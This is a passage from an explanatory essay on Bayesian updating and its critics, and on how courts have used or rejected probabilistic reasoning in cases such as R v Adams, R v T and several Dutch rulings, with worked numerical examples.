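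Miriam Schoenfield objects that Greaves and Wallace's result covers only some kinds of learning. Their proof assumes that the things a person might learn are exclusive and exhaustive, and that the person is sure to learn only truths. In *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* (2017), Schoenfield shows that in other cases the most accurate plan is to condition on the fact that one learned a proposition, not just on the proposition itself.

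A version of a well-known puzzle shows the difference. One of three suspects, A, B and C, committed a burglary, and each is equally likely to have done it. A detective who knows the culprit agrees to give A's lawyer the name of an innocent person, either B or C, and will toss a coin if both are innocent. He names B. If the lawyer conditions on "B is innocent", the probability that A is guilty rises from 1/3 to 1/2. But the detective had a 1/2 chance of naming B if A is guilty, and was certain to name B if C is guilty. Conditioning on what the detective did gives

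P(A guilty | detective names B) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

The assumption fails because the lawyer might have learned that B was innocent or that C was, and both could be true. This objection corrects the rule more than it refutes it, because Bayes' rule still gives the correct answer when applied to a fuller description of the evidence. The objection matters in practice whenever somebody chooses which findings to pass on.

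The other assumption, that people become certain only of truths, is easier to remove. Michael Rescorla drew attention to it and gave a betting argument that doesn't need it, and Pettigrew (2020) removed it from the accuracy argument.

### Cox's argument

In 1946, the physicist Richard Cox took a different route. He asked what any sensible measure of plausibility would have to be like, without assuming that it was a probability. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, sets out the requirements, of which these are the most important:

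- The plausibility of a statement is a single number.
- The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and does not rise when A becomes more plausible.
- The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B.

Let F be the function that combines the two numbers in the last requirement. One can work out the plausibility of "A and B and C" by combining B and C first, or by combining A and B first. Both routes should give the same answer. If x is the plausibility of A given B and C, y is that of B given C, and z is that of C, then

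F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

If F is also continuous and always increases when either of its inputs does, it must be multiplication, possibly after a change of scale. The requirement about "not A" then makes the plausibilities of A and "not A" add to 1 on that scale. These are the rules of probability, and Bayes' rule follows from them. People may use another scale, such as odds, but their reasoning has to match probability theory.

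Cox's argument excludes the rule of taking the lower of the two numbers as the plausibility that both claims are true. Suppose the plausibility that a man was at the scene is 0.3, and the plausibility that he struck the victim if he was there is 0.4. Under this rule, the plausibility that he was there and struck the victim is 0.3. If a witness's testimony then raised the 0.4 to 0.9, the result would still be 0.3, although the case against him had become much stronger.

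Halpern (1999), in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, objects that the proof needs further, much less natural assumptions. The equation above has to hold for all values of x, y and z, but with a finite number of statements, only some combinations of values occur. Halpern constructed a finite example that satisfies Cox's basic requirements but does not match probability theory. Adding statements about unrelated coin tosses can fill the gaps, but then people must have degrees of belief about events that never interested them. Van Horn answers that a general logic of plausibility should be able to handle any problem, including ones with coin tosses. That is reasonable for a general theory, but it gives less reason to insist on probability for one small problem.

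Cox's framework also largely builds in the norm about learning, because every plausibility in it is relative to a state of information. Someone who learns E and nothing else moves to the plausibilities for their earlier information plus E.

### Extra credit for the best explanation

Some philosophers think that the explanation that best explains the evidence deserves extra probability. Van Fraassen wrote down a simple rule of this kind in 1989 to criticise the idea. Igor Douven has defended such rules.

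After the investigator finds petrol at the workshop fire, conditionalization gives probabilities of 0.51 for arson, 0.32 for a cigarette and 0.18 for an electrical fault. If arson explains the petrol best, she might add a bonus of 0.10 to its probability and then divide all three probabilities by 1.10 so that they sum to 1. Arson would rise to 0.55, and the others would fall to 0.29 and 0.16. If she planned this in advance, a bookmaker could guarantee a profit of about 35p on a £100 bet with her. Her loss is small because the bonus is small and finding petrol is improbable.

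The best evidence for such a bonus comes from computer simulations by Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011). Each member of a group tosses a coin with the same unknown bias, updates on the results, and then averages their beliefs with those of some other members. When the group repeated this many times, van Fraassen's rule led to more accurate beliefs on average than conditionalization.

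Richard Pettigrew replies that the members use conditionalization only for their own tosses. Averaging is not how Bayes' rule would treat other people's opinions, and the bonus may just make up for that mistake. The simulations therefore do not show that the bonus would help somebody who used Bayes' rule for all the evidence. Bayes' rule also already rewards one kind of good explanation, because an explanation that makes the evidence more probable has a higher likelihood. Giving it a bonus for the same reason counts that advantage twice. (Some legal scholars want courts to compare whole stories instead, which is a view about verdicts more than about updating.)

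### Likelihood ratios without priors

The statistician Richard Royall distinguished three questions: what the evidence shows, what to believe and what to do. In his view, the likelihood ratio alone answers the first. Finding petrol favours arson over an electrical fault by a factor of 40, whatever anyone believed beforehand.

This approach has a clear advantage when people disagree about the prior or when setting it is not the expert's job. In his example of two bloodstains, MacKay calculates only the likelihood ratio and leaves the prior to be set from the other evidence in the case. Meester, a mathematician who often advises courts, criticises experts who supply every prior themselves, because many of those priors lie outside their expertise.

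But a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient, and a court has to reach a verdict. The two women described earlier have the same likelihood ratio after a positive mammogram, and without priors the doctor cannot tell that one is much more likely to have cancer than the other. Sometimes even the ratio cannot be calculated without priors, as when the alternative to arson is simply "not arson". Reporting likelihood ratios is therefore a sensible way to divide the work between an expert and a court, but the ratios still have to be combined with priors.

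### Leaving some belief unassigned

Meester gives an example that is hard for probability theory. A man and a woman were in a car that caused an accident, and there is no evidence about which of them was driving. Having little reason to believe that the man drove is not a reason to believe that the woman did. But the two probabilities must add up to 1, so if the probability that the man drove is low, the probability that the woman drove must be high.

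The mathematician Glenn Shafer developed belief functions for cases like this, and Kerkvliet and Meester have worked on them more recently. A belief function can give a belief of 1 to "one of them drove" while giving 0 to each person. Suppose a witness says that the woman drove, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the witness saw the driver clearly and a 40 per cent chance that the witness guessed at random. Shafer's approach gives a belief of 0.6 that the woman drove and 0 that the man did, and leaves 0.4 unassigned. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.8 that the woman drove, because it divides the 0.4 equally between the two.

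Belief functions thus distinguish ignorance from evidence that two possibilities are equally likely, whereas a probability of 0.5 could mean either. If the couple had tossed a coin to decide who would drive, a belief function would give 0.5 to each of them being the driver.

Shafer also argues that probabilities cannot represent ignorance consistently, because equal priors depend on how the possibilities are listed, as they did for the breathless patient's diagnoses. The probability of life near the star Sirius is 1/2 if the list is "life" and "no life", but 1/3 if it is "life", "planets without life" and "no planets". Van Horn replies that the lists reflect different information, since anyone who uses the longer one knows that life requires a planet. This explains how both answers could be reasonable, but not which prior to use when we know very little. Van Horn accepts that Bayesians have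 proposed many ways to represent ignorance without agreeing on one.

The betting argument does not settle the matter either, because it assumes that people will buy and sell a bet at the same price. If beliefs of 0 were selling prices, a bookmaker could get a £100 bet on each person in the car for nothing and be sure of winning £100. A defender of belief functions can avoid this sure loss by treating beliefs as the highest prices worth paying for a bet, but not as selling prices. Belief functions do make decisions harder, however. A doctor can compare a probability with a treatment threshold of 10 per cent, but a belief of 5 per cent in the disease, with 30 per cent unassigned, gives a range of 5 to 35 per cent, which includes the threshold.

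### Ranges of priors

Another way to represent ignorance is to replace the single prior with a range. Its supporters go further than a sensitivity analysis by treating the whole range as the person's state of belief. They still apply Bayes' rule, but to every prior in the range. If a woman's probability of cancer is between 1 and 10 per cent, a positive mammogram raises it to between 7.8 and 48 per cent.

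A range shows how much of the conclusion comes from the evidence and how much from the prior, but it may not settle a decision. With a treatment threshold of 10 per cent, some probabilities in this range favour treatment and others do not, so the doctor needs another rule to decide.

Very wide ranges of priors can also make it impossible to learn from evidence. Suppose a juror who wants to assume nothing accepts every prior from 1 in a billion to 999,999,999 in a billion. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the bottom of the range only to about 1 in a million, while the top stays close to 1. The juror has seen strong evidence and still considers almost any probability of guilt possible. Narrowing the range requires the same kind of judgement as choosing a single prior, though with less precision.

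### When the evidence itself is uncertain

Conditionalization assumes that a person becomes certain of the evidence. In practice, a stain may be faint or a message hard to hear. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases in 1965. If E is the evidence and H an explanation,

New P(H) = P(H | E) × new P(E) + P(H | not E) × new P(not E)

Suppose the woman gets a crackling voicemail about her mammogram, and after listening to it she is 70 per cent sure that the result was positive. Her probability of cancer is 7.8 per cent if it was positive and 0.2 per cent if it was negative, so

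New P(cancer) = 0.078 × 0.70 + 0.002 × 0.30 = 0.055

If she were certain of a positive result, the second term would disappear and the rule would give 7.8 per cent, as conditionalization does.

The 70 per cent must be her probability of a positive result after taking everything into account, including how rare positive results are. It is easily confused with the reliability of the message. Suppose she would hear this message 70 per cent of the time if the result were positive and 30 per cent of the time if it were negative. Her odds of a positive result then rise from 0.103 / 0.897 to 0.27, which is a probability of 21 per cent, and her probability of cancer is 1.8 per cent. Using 70 per cent instead of 21 per cent would make her probability of cancer three times too high.

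Jeffrey's rule also assumes that the experience does not change P(H | E) and P(H | not E). If the nurse on the voicemail sounded worried, that might be evidence of cancer beyond the result itself, and the woman should not keep the old figures. The betting argument extends to Jeffrey's rule, but again it counts only against people who plan to break the rule. The accuracy argument extends less neatly. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew found that one way of minimising the squared-error penalty gives a different rule, and Ben Levinstein takes this as a reason to reject the squared-error score.

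### What "correct" means

None of these arguments guarantees that a posterior is close to the truth. MacKay notes that people with the same information and assumptions will get the same answer from Bayes' rule. That answer is correct in the sense that it is coherent with those inputs. A doctor who gives a woman with no symptoms a 90 per cent prior probability of breast cancer will correctly calculate 98.7 per cent after a positive mammogram, but the result is absurd because the prior is absurd. Lopez makes the same point in *Epistemology, Probability, and Science* with the example of a sports fan, who can be 99.9 per cent sure that the local team will win the championship and still be coherent, provided their other beliefs are consistent with that.

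People can also reconsider their inputs without being incoherent. Pettigrew and Briggs compare this to buying a cinema ticket in the morning and selling it for less in the afternoon. The two decisions together guarantee a loss, but changing your mind is not irrational. A doctor who calculates a 7.8 per cent probability of cancer and thinks it is far too low may have overlooked something, such as a family history that makes the 1 per cent prior wrong for this patient. She can then change the prior and calculate again. But if she still accepts the prior and the accuracy of the test, she has no grounds for believing the probability is 80 per cent.

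## Who should apply the rule in court, and is a high posterior enough for a verdict?

In 1970, Finkelstein and Fairley proposed that experts explain Bayes' rule to jurors. Each juror would choose a prior from the other evidence, and the expert would show how far a match should raise it. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a print like the one on a murder weapon. A matching print then raises a prior of 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent, a prior of 1 per cent to 91 per cent, and a prior of 25 per cent to 99.7 per cent. Thompson and Schumann count Finkelstein and Fairley among the writers who thought jurors would underuse statistical evidence.

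Laurence Tribe, a law professor at Harvard, replied in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that other writers had greatly exaggerated the value of such methods. He feared that jurors would trust a calculation because they could not follow it. One of his examples was the 1899 trial of Alfred Dreyfus, a French army officer accused of writing a document that fell into German hands. A prosecution witness found four coincidences among 26 letters in the document. He gave each a probability of 0.2 and calculated the probability of four in normal writing as 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. But that is the probability of four coincidences in four attempts. In 26 independent attempts, the probability of at least four is about 79 per cent. Lawyers on both sides said they had not understood a word of the mathematics, and the judges convicted Dreyfus.

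Even if this was simply bad mathematics, Tribe argues that a method's likely misuse counts against allowing it. Correct calculations could also distort a trial. In *Collins*, jurors had no figure for the chance that the witnesses were lying or mistaken, so they might have left it out and relied on the prosecutor's number. Tribe also thought that trials serve values other than accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his fear that jurors who saw their role as mechanical would forget their "humanizing function", but argues that this is a reason to teach jurors about numbers.

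In the experiment with the matching hair, most of the mock jurors gave the match too little weight, which fits Finkelstein and Fairley's worry better than Tribe's. But nobody explained Bayes' rule to the jurors, so the experiment did not test the proposal.

### The calculation in *R v Adams*

An English defence team tried something close to the proposal in the 1990s. Denis Adams was on trial for rape. His DNA matched semen from the victim, and he lived locally. The prosecution gave a random match probability of 1 in 200 million, while the defence argued for 1 in 20 million or even 1 in 2 million. The other evidence favoured Adams. The victim had described a man in his twenties, but Adams was 37. She did not pick him out at an identity parade, and his girlfriend said he had spent the night with her.

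The statistician Peter Donnelly, who also wrote about database searches, explained Bayes' rule to the jury for the defence. Aitken and Taroni (2008), in *Fundamentals of statistical evidence*, give the illustrative figures:

| Evidence | Probability if guilty | Probability if innocent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA match (defence figure) | 1 | 1 in 20 million | 20 million |
| Failed identification | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1/9 |
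| Alibi | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1/2 |

The prior odds were 1 to 200,000, so the calculation was

Posterior odds = (1 / 200,000) × 20,000,000 × (1/9) × (1/2) = 5.6

This is a probability of guilt of 85 per cent. Without the identification and the alibi, it would have been 99 per cent. The result also depends heavily on the disputed DNA figure:

| Random match probability | Posterior odds of guilt | Probability of guilt |
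|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 million | 0.56 to 1 | 36% |
| 1 in 20 million | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 1 in 200 million | 56 to 1 | 98% |

If proof beyond reasonable doubt means 95 per cent, the jury should have convicted only if it accepted the prosecution's DNA figure. The calculation therefore showed that the disagreement over this figure mattered most. But it left out laboratory error. If the laboratory reported a false match once in 100,000 comparisons, the probability of guilt would be only about 3 per cent. The calculation also left out relatives, although Adams had a half-brother in his twenties whose DNA nobody had tested.

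### Why the Court of Appeal rejected the method

The jury convicted Adams. In 1996, the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge had not told the jurors what to do if they did not want to use Bayes' rule. The court also held that the method intruded on the jurors' role, and that they should apply their "individual common sense and knowledge of the world" rather than a formula.

For the retrial, statisticians from both sides wrote a questionnaire. It asked, for example, how likely the victim would be to say that Adams looked nothing like her attacker if he was the attacker, and how likely if he was not. Jurors could write their answers in boxes and combine them with a formula. The second jury also convicted, and this time the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal. The court called such evidence "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment", and ruled that in similar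 cases experts should not encourage jurors to put numbers on non-scientific evidence.

The court had some reason to worry that the formula would confuse jurors. In the Green syndrome trial, most doctors failed at a much simpler calculation even with a graphic, whereas these jurors had to choose several numbers and combine them. But the judges did not show that the calculation was wrong. Without the formula, jurors still have to decide how far a failed identification offsets a match with a probability of 1 in 20 million, and few people have experience judging such numbers.

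The Court of Appeal's guidance on DNA evidence uses counts instead. With a random match probability of 1 in 20 million, a judge would tell the jury that two or three other people in Britain probably match, and that they must use the other evidence to decide whether the defendant or one of those people is guilty. This applies the reasoning of the island problem without the formula. It prevents the prosecutor's fallacy, but leaves jurors to weigh the other evidence by themselves.

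### A shoe print and an undisclosed calculation

In a later murder case, *R v T*, the prosecution's expert compared shoe prints from the scene with a pair of Nike trainers from the defendant's house. His report gave "a moderate degree of scientific evidence" that the trainers had made the prints. It did not mention that he had calculated a likelihood ratio, which a statistician's blog post, *Bayesianism Not Banned in Britain* (2011), sets out:

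| Feature | Basis of the figure | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sole pattern | 20% of shoes in a forensic database | 5 |
| Size 11 | 3% of shoes, raised to 10% because prints show size imprecisely | 10 |
| Wear | Excluded half of similar shoes | 2 |
| Damage | Excluded very few others | 1 |
| All four, multiplied | | 100 |

The jury heard different figures. Under cross-examination, the expert compared about 786,000 pairs of this model with nearly 300 million pairs of sports shoes. According to the blog post, these figures would give a ratio of 13,200, making the evidence seem over 100 times as strong as it did in the expert's own calculation.

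The Court of Appeal ruled that the data could not support either calculation. A pattern might be common in one area because a local shop had discounted the shoes or a group of friends had all bought them. The likelihood ratio would then be much lower, as it was for the work boots that a factory issued to its staff. The judges concluded that experts should not use a formula for footwear in most cases, and should not use likelihood ratios outside DNA and possibly other fields with firm statistics. They also held that hiding the calculation from the jury was contrary to open justice.

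Accounts differ on why the conviction was overturned. The blog post attributes the decision to the undisclosed calculation. The Open University's *Expert evidence and forensic science in the courtroom* points to a mistake about damage. The prints apparently showed damage that the trainers did not have. This should have counted in the defendant's favour, with a ratio below 1, but the expert gave it a ratio of 1.

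Many scientists objected to the ruling. William Thompson, one of the researchers behind the matching-hair experiment, called it "a judicial blunder". According to the Open University, the mistake about damage was discovered only because the expert had written down his reasoning. The blog post defends the judges on the grounds that experts had formed their opinions from experience and then found numbers to fit them. According to the post, nobody in the case used Bayes' rule, because nobody supplied a prior.

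The judges were right that weak data cannot support a precise ratio, and that the defence should be able to challenge the figures. But an expert who reports "moderate" support based on experience still needs an estimate of how common such shoes are. Leaving out the ratio does not improve that estimate and makes it harder to check.

### The expert's ratio and the court's prior

Forensic scientists in much of Europe now report how probable their findings are under at least two explanations and leave the prior to the court. According to Mackor, the Netherlands Forensic Institute has done this since about 2005. Its experts do not estimate priors because they never see all the evidence in a case, and much of it lies outside their expertise.

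The institute often gives the ratio in words. In its example, the findings are "much more likely" if the suspect's shoe made the print than if another shoe with a similar profile and size did. "Much more likely" means 100 to 10,000 times as likely. If the prior probability is 1 in 1,000, the posterior could be anywhere from 9 to 91 per cent. Countries also use different words for the same ratio. On the scale used in *R v T*, a ratio of 500 would be "moderately strong" support and 5,000 would be "strong" support, while both are "much more likely" on the Dutch scale.

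Mackor reports that judges often misread such a conclusion as the probability that the suspect's shoe made the print. Dividing the work gives each task to the right person, but does not ensure that the court can do its part. Aitken and Taroni prefer the likelihood ratio to other ways of presenting evidence, but accept that jurors and lawyers find it difficult.

The expert also needs to know what the defence argues, because this determines the relevant population. Aitken and Taroni give the example of a murder in New Zealand where a witness saw a man of Māori appearance running away. If the Māori defendant says the witness mistook him for another man, the expert should use the frequency of the DNA profile among Māori. If he admits running away but says somebody else was the killer, the expert should use its frequency in the whole country.

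### Dutch courts and models of a whole case

Some experts have gone further and applied Bayes' rule to all the evidence in a case. Mackor discusses five Dutch rulings on such models. The first came in 2015, when the Court of Appeal in The Hague reviewed the case of six people from Breda. The prosecution had submitted a Bayesian analysis, but the court did not rely on it because scientists disagreed about whether the method was reliable in complex cases, where many findings depend on each other.

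In 2016, a district court disregarded a report in which the philosopher Ton Derksen suggested that the defendant was probably innocent. It called Bayes' theorem "a controversial rule" and held that guilt was not a question for probability theory. The appeal court in 's-Hertogenbosch also rejected Derksen's analysis in 2018, partly because it thought the method assumed that all the evidence was independent. The same court had refused in 2017 to appoint an expert the prosecution wanted for a similar analysis. In 2020, the court clarified that forensic institutes agree on using the method for forensic evidence, and that only its use for whole cases is in dispute.

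Mackor thinks the courts were right to refuse these models, but often for the wrong reasons. Bayes' rule is not controversial as mathematics, and a Bayesian network can represent findings that depend on each other. The problem is that one expert would have to choose the explanations, select the evidence and estimate the strength of everything from eyewitness testimony to DNA. Nobody has all the expertise this requires, and the expert would in effect replace the judge.

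### Should judges build the model themselves?

Some English judges have already used probabilities without an expert. Mostyn did so in *Re D*, and Hunt and Mostyn describe another example, *Re L*, a 2017 case about a ten-year-old girl who had died by strangulation. Mr Justice Francis put the probability at about 10 per cent for suicide and about 45 per cent each for an accident and an act by a family member. He stressed that the figures were not accurate, but concluded that the local authority had not proved that a relative killed her. In *Re A* (2018), the Court of Appeal criticised this use of probability, citing Lord Justice Toulson's view that a past event either happened or did not.

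Mackor suggests that judges use a model only as a check. They would first reach a provisional view in the usual way, then build a Bayesian network with help from the court's forensic adviser and compare the two. While drawing the network, they would have to ask, for example, whether two witnesses had talked to each other before giving statements. If the network's result differed from their provisional view, they would check both for mistakes. A simpler version, which the forensic statistician Marjan Sjerps also considers useful, is a rough calculation with only the most important evidence. Dutch specialists call this "Bayes on a beer mat".

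Spaić (2026), in *What Goes Around Comes Around*, objects that the result depends on the same modelling choices, whoever makes them. Judges usually lack training in Bayesian modelling, so the forensic adviser would help to decide which explanations and connections the network includes. The parties can challenge an expert's report in court, but they might never learn what an adviser suggested in private. Spaić also sees a dilemma in using the model to check the judges' own conclusion. A matching result would add little, but the judges would have no rule for deciding which result to follow if the two differed.

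The dilemma is less serious than it sounds. A doctor can ask for a second opinion without deciding in advance which opinion to follow, because a disagreement is a reason to look again. Judges must choose between explanations and decide which evidence matters even without a model. The objection about the adviser is stronger, because it concerns influence that the parties cannot see. Publishing the network with the judgment would partly answer it, but the court would already have reached its verdict.

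Hampson proposes a checklist without any numbers. Besides asking which explanation seems more probable beforehand, it asks judges:

- whether the explanations are exclusive and exhaustive;
- how far they would expect each finding if an explanation were true, and how far if it were false;
- whether any findings depend on each other;
- what assumptions connect a finding to guilt.

For example, the last question matters if fibres at a burglary match the defendant's blue hoodie, because somebody else could have been wearing it. Judges can skip any question they have already considered.

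The checklist resembles the questionnaire from the Adams retrial, without the boxes and the formula. It could show that a court had overlooked an explanation, but not whether a DNA match outweighs a failed identification. Nobody has yet tested whether it improves judges' reasoning.

### When 99 per cent does not seem enough

However a court arrives at a posterior, it still has to decide whether the probability is high enough for a verdict. The usual probabilistic interpretation is that a civil claim needs more than 50 per cent and a criminal conviction perhaps 95 per cent. This could explain why O. J. Simpson was acquitted in a criminal trial but lost a civil one over the same killing: a probability of 80 per cent would justify both verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three imaginary cases in which a threshold seems to give the wrong answer:

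- **The gatecrasher.** A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, and only 499 of them paid. Nobody knows which, so the probability that any given spectator did not pay is 50.1 per cent.
- **The blue bus.** A bus runs over Mrs Brown, who is colour-blind. The Blue Bus company owns 80 per cent of the buses in town and Red Bus owns the rest.
- **The prisoners.** A hundred prisoners are in a yard, and 99 of them attack and kill a guard. Nobody can tell which one took no part, so each has a 99 per cent probability of guilt.

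Most people think that the rodeo's organisers and Mrs Brown should not win on these figures alone, and that a court should not convict any of the prisoners. If the organisers could sue every spectator, they would win 1,000 cases, 499 of them against people who had paid.

Some defenders of thresholds reply that this reaction is a bias. Suppose each company had owned half the buses, and a witness who is right 70 per cent of the time said that the bus was blue. Many people would be more willing to find against Blue Bus, although the probability would be 70 per cent rather than 80. If courts want as few mistakes as possible, they should prefer the stronger evidence, even if it is only a statistic.

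### What could be missing

One explanation is that the lack of any evidence beyond a statistic is itself suspicious. Mrs Brown could have asked for the companies' timetables. Suppose she produces none, and that this is four times as likely if the bus was red as if it was blue, because the timetables would then have hurt her case. The odds for a blue bus fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so she no longer meets the standard. Bayes' rule can therefore explain this case without giving up the threshold. This explanation does not work for the prisoners, because that example assumes that no more evidence exists.

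Another answer is that verdicts should discourage people from causing harm. Convicting a prisoner because 99 out of 100 took part in an attack gives him no reason to stay out of it, since he would face the same statistic either way. In the bus case, a court that always found against the larger company would make Blue Bus pay for Red Bus's accidents too. American courts have sometimes used market shares when no better evidence was available, as in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where several companies had sold the same harmful drug. If Blue Bus paid 80 per cent of the damages in every such case and Red Bus 20 per cent, each would pay roughly for the accidents it caused. A criminal court cannot use this solution, because it cannot divide a conviction in proportion to the probability of guilt.

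Some scholars argue that courts should look at the likelihood ratio as well as the posterior. The ratio depends on what counts as the evidence. The statistic that 99 of the 100 prisoners in the yard took part seems to have a ratio of 1, because the prosecution could present it against any of them, guilty or innocent. But if the prison has 1,000 inmates, the probability that a randomly chosen one took part is 9.9 per cent, and learning that he was in the yard raises it to 99 per cent. His presence there has a likelihood ratio of 901, which makes it strong evidence against him, even though it does not distinguish him from the one innocent man.

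Other philosophers think that a verdict requires knowledge, and that nobody can know from a statistic alone that a particular prisoner is guilty, just as nobody can know before the draw that a lottery ticket will lose. A related proposal is that a verdict needs evidence that could mislead only if something had gone wrong. If a witness wrongly identifies a prisoner, there must be an explanation, such as poor light or a lie, but no such explanation is needed if a court relies on the statistic and convicts the one innocent prisoner.

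These accounts fit the usual reactions to the puzzles, but they could lead courts to prefer less reliable evidence. If a random match probability counts as a mere statistic, the accounts would rule out a conviction based on a DNA match alone, however rare the profile, but might allow one based on the word of a fallible witness. Philosophers disagree about whether a DNA match is the same kind of evidence as the statistics in the prisoners puzzle. Some American appeal courts have upheld convictions based on a match from a database search, with no other evidence.

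### Does fitting a profile make someone more likely to be guilty?

Real prosecutors are more likely to have statistics about types of people. In *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) imagine an area where people with previous burglary convictions commit 80 per cent of the burglaries but make up 1 per cent of the population. A previous conviction then seems to have a likelihood ratio of about 80. If other evidence had already put the probability of guilt at 50 per cent, a previous conviction would raise it to about 99 per cent.

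Di Bello and colleagues reject this calculation because the 80 per cent is an average over all burglaries. The figure might be very different for daytime burglaries in a wealthy district by a skilled lock-picker. They conclude that the likelihood ratio for the particular burglary is unknown and a court should not treat the suspect's record as evidence that he committed it. The record may still help predict whether he will commit a burglary in future, which is closer to the question a judge faces when deciding on bail.

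This is a good reason not to apply the 80 per cent to every burglary, but it does not show that the record is worthless. When the type of burglary is unknown, Bayes' rule averages over the possible types, as it does with any vague explanation. Di Bello and colleagues reject such averaging, and this rejection is the disputed step in their argument. A court could also exclude the record for other reasons. For example, the police may have suspected the man because of it, and admitting it would put people with past convictions at greater risk of being wrongly convicted.

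### Comparing whole accounts of what happened

The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think that courts compare the two sides' accounts and ask which explains the evidence better, rather than using a probability threshold. In this theory, called relative plausibility, an account is more plausible if it is consistent and simple, covers more of the evidence and fits what people know about the world. In a criminal trial, the prosecution's account must be much more plausible than the defence's.

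Allen and Pardo argue that this avoids inventing numbers and is closer to how people judge evidence, as a whole instead of one item at a time. They also think it solves a puzzle about claims with several parts. Suppose a plaintiff must prove that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused an injury. If each part has a probability of 0.7 and they are independent, the probability of both is 0.49. The plaintiff has proved each part, but the whole claim is more likely false than true.

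Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, replies that the two theories do not compete. Relative plausibility describes the task, which is to compare explanations, while probability theory provides a way to carry it out. In the same way, "put these numbers in order" describes a task that a computer could perform by several methods. If people's judgements of plausibility meet Cox's requirements, they must behave like probabilities. The relative plausibility of two accounts is then simply their posterior odds:

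Relative plausibility = P(prosecution's account | E) / P(defence's account | E)

On this view, a juror doesn't need to calculate anything or consider each finding separately. Bayes' rule also applies to the evidence as a whole, and the explanatory virtues can affect the priors and likelihoods. The argument succeeds if plausibility must meet Cox's requirements, but someone who prefers belief functions would deny that it must.

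Even if the two theories are compatible, posterior odds do not solve the puzzle about claims with two parts. Lazic multiplies the odds for each part, (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3), to get 5.4 to 1 in the plaintiff's favour. But this compares both parts being true with both being false:

| Careless? | Caused the injury? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.49 |
| Yes | No | 0.21 |
| No | Yes | 0.21 |
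| No | No | 0.09 |

The plaintiff's full account is more probable than any single alternative, but the driver wins if either part of it is false, which has probability 0.51. Whether the plaintiff should win depends on whether the law requires proof of each part separately or of the whole claim. Probability theory can show how these rules differ, but not which one the law should use.

Comparing two accounts can also leave out a third, as nearly happened in *Re D*. Suppose the probabilities in *Re L* had been 45 per cent that a relative killed the girl, 35 per cent that her death was an accident and 20 per cent that it was suicide. If the family had argued only for an accident, the local authority's account would have been the more plausible, even though the probability that no relative killed her was 55 per cent.

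Lazic suggests that prior odds of 1 to 1 may be appropriate in many cases, with facts such as base rates treated as part of the evidence. This works only if the court includes those facts. In *Adams*, starting from even odds and leaving out the number of other men who could have been the attacker would have given posterior odds of about 1.1 million to 1 instead of 5.6 to 1.
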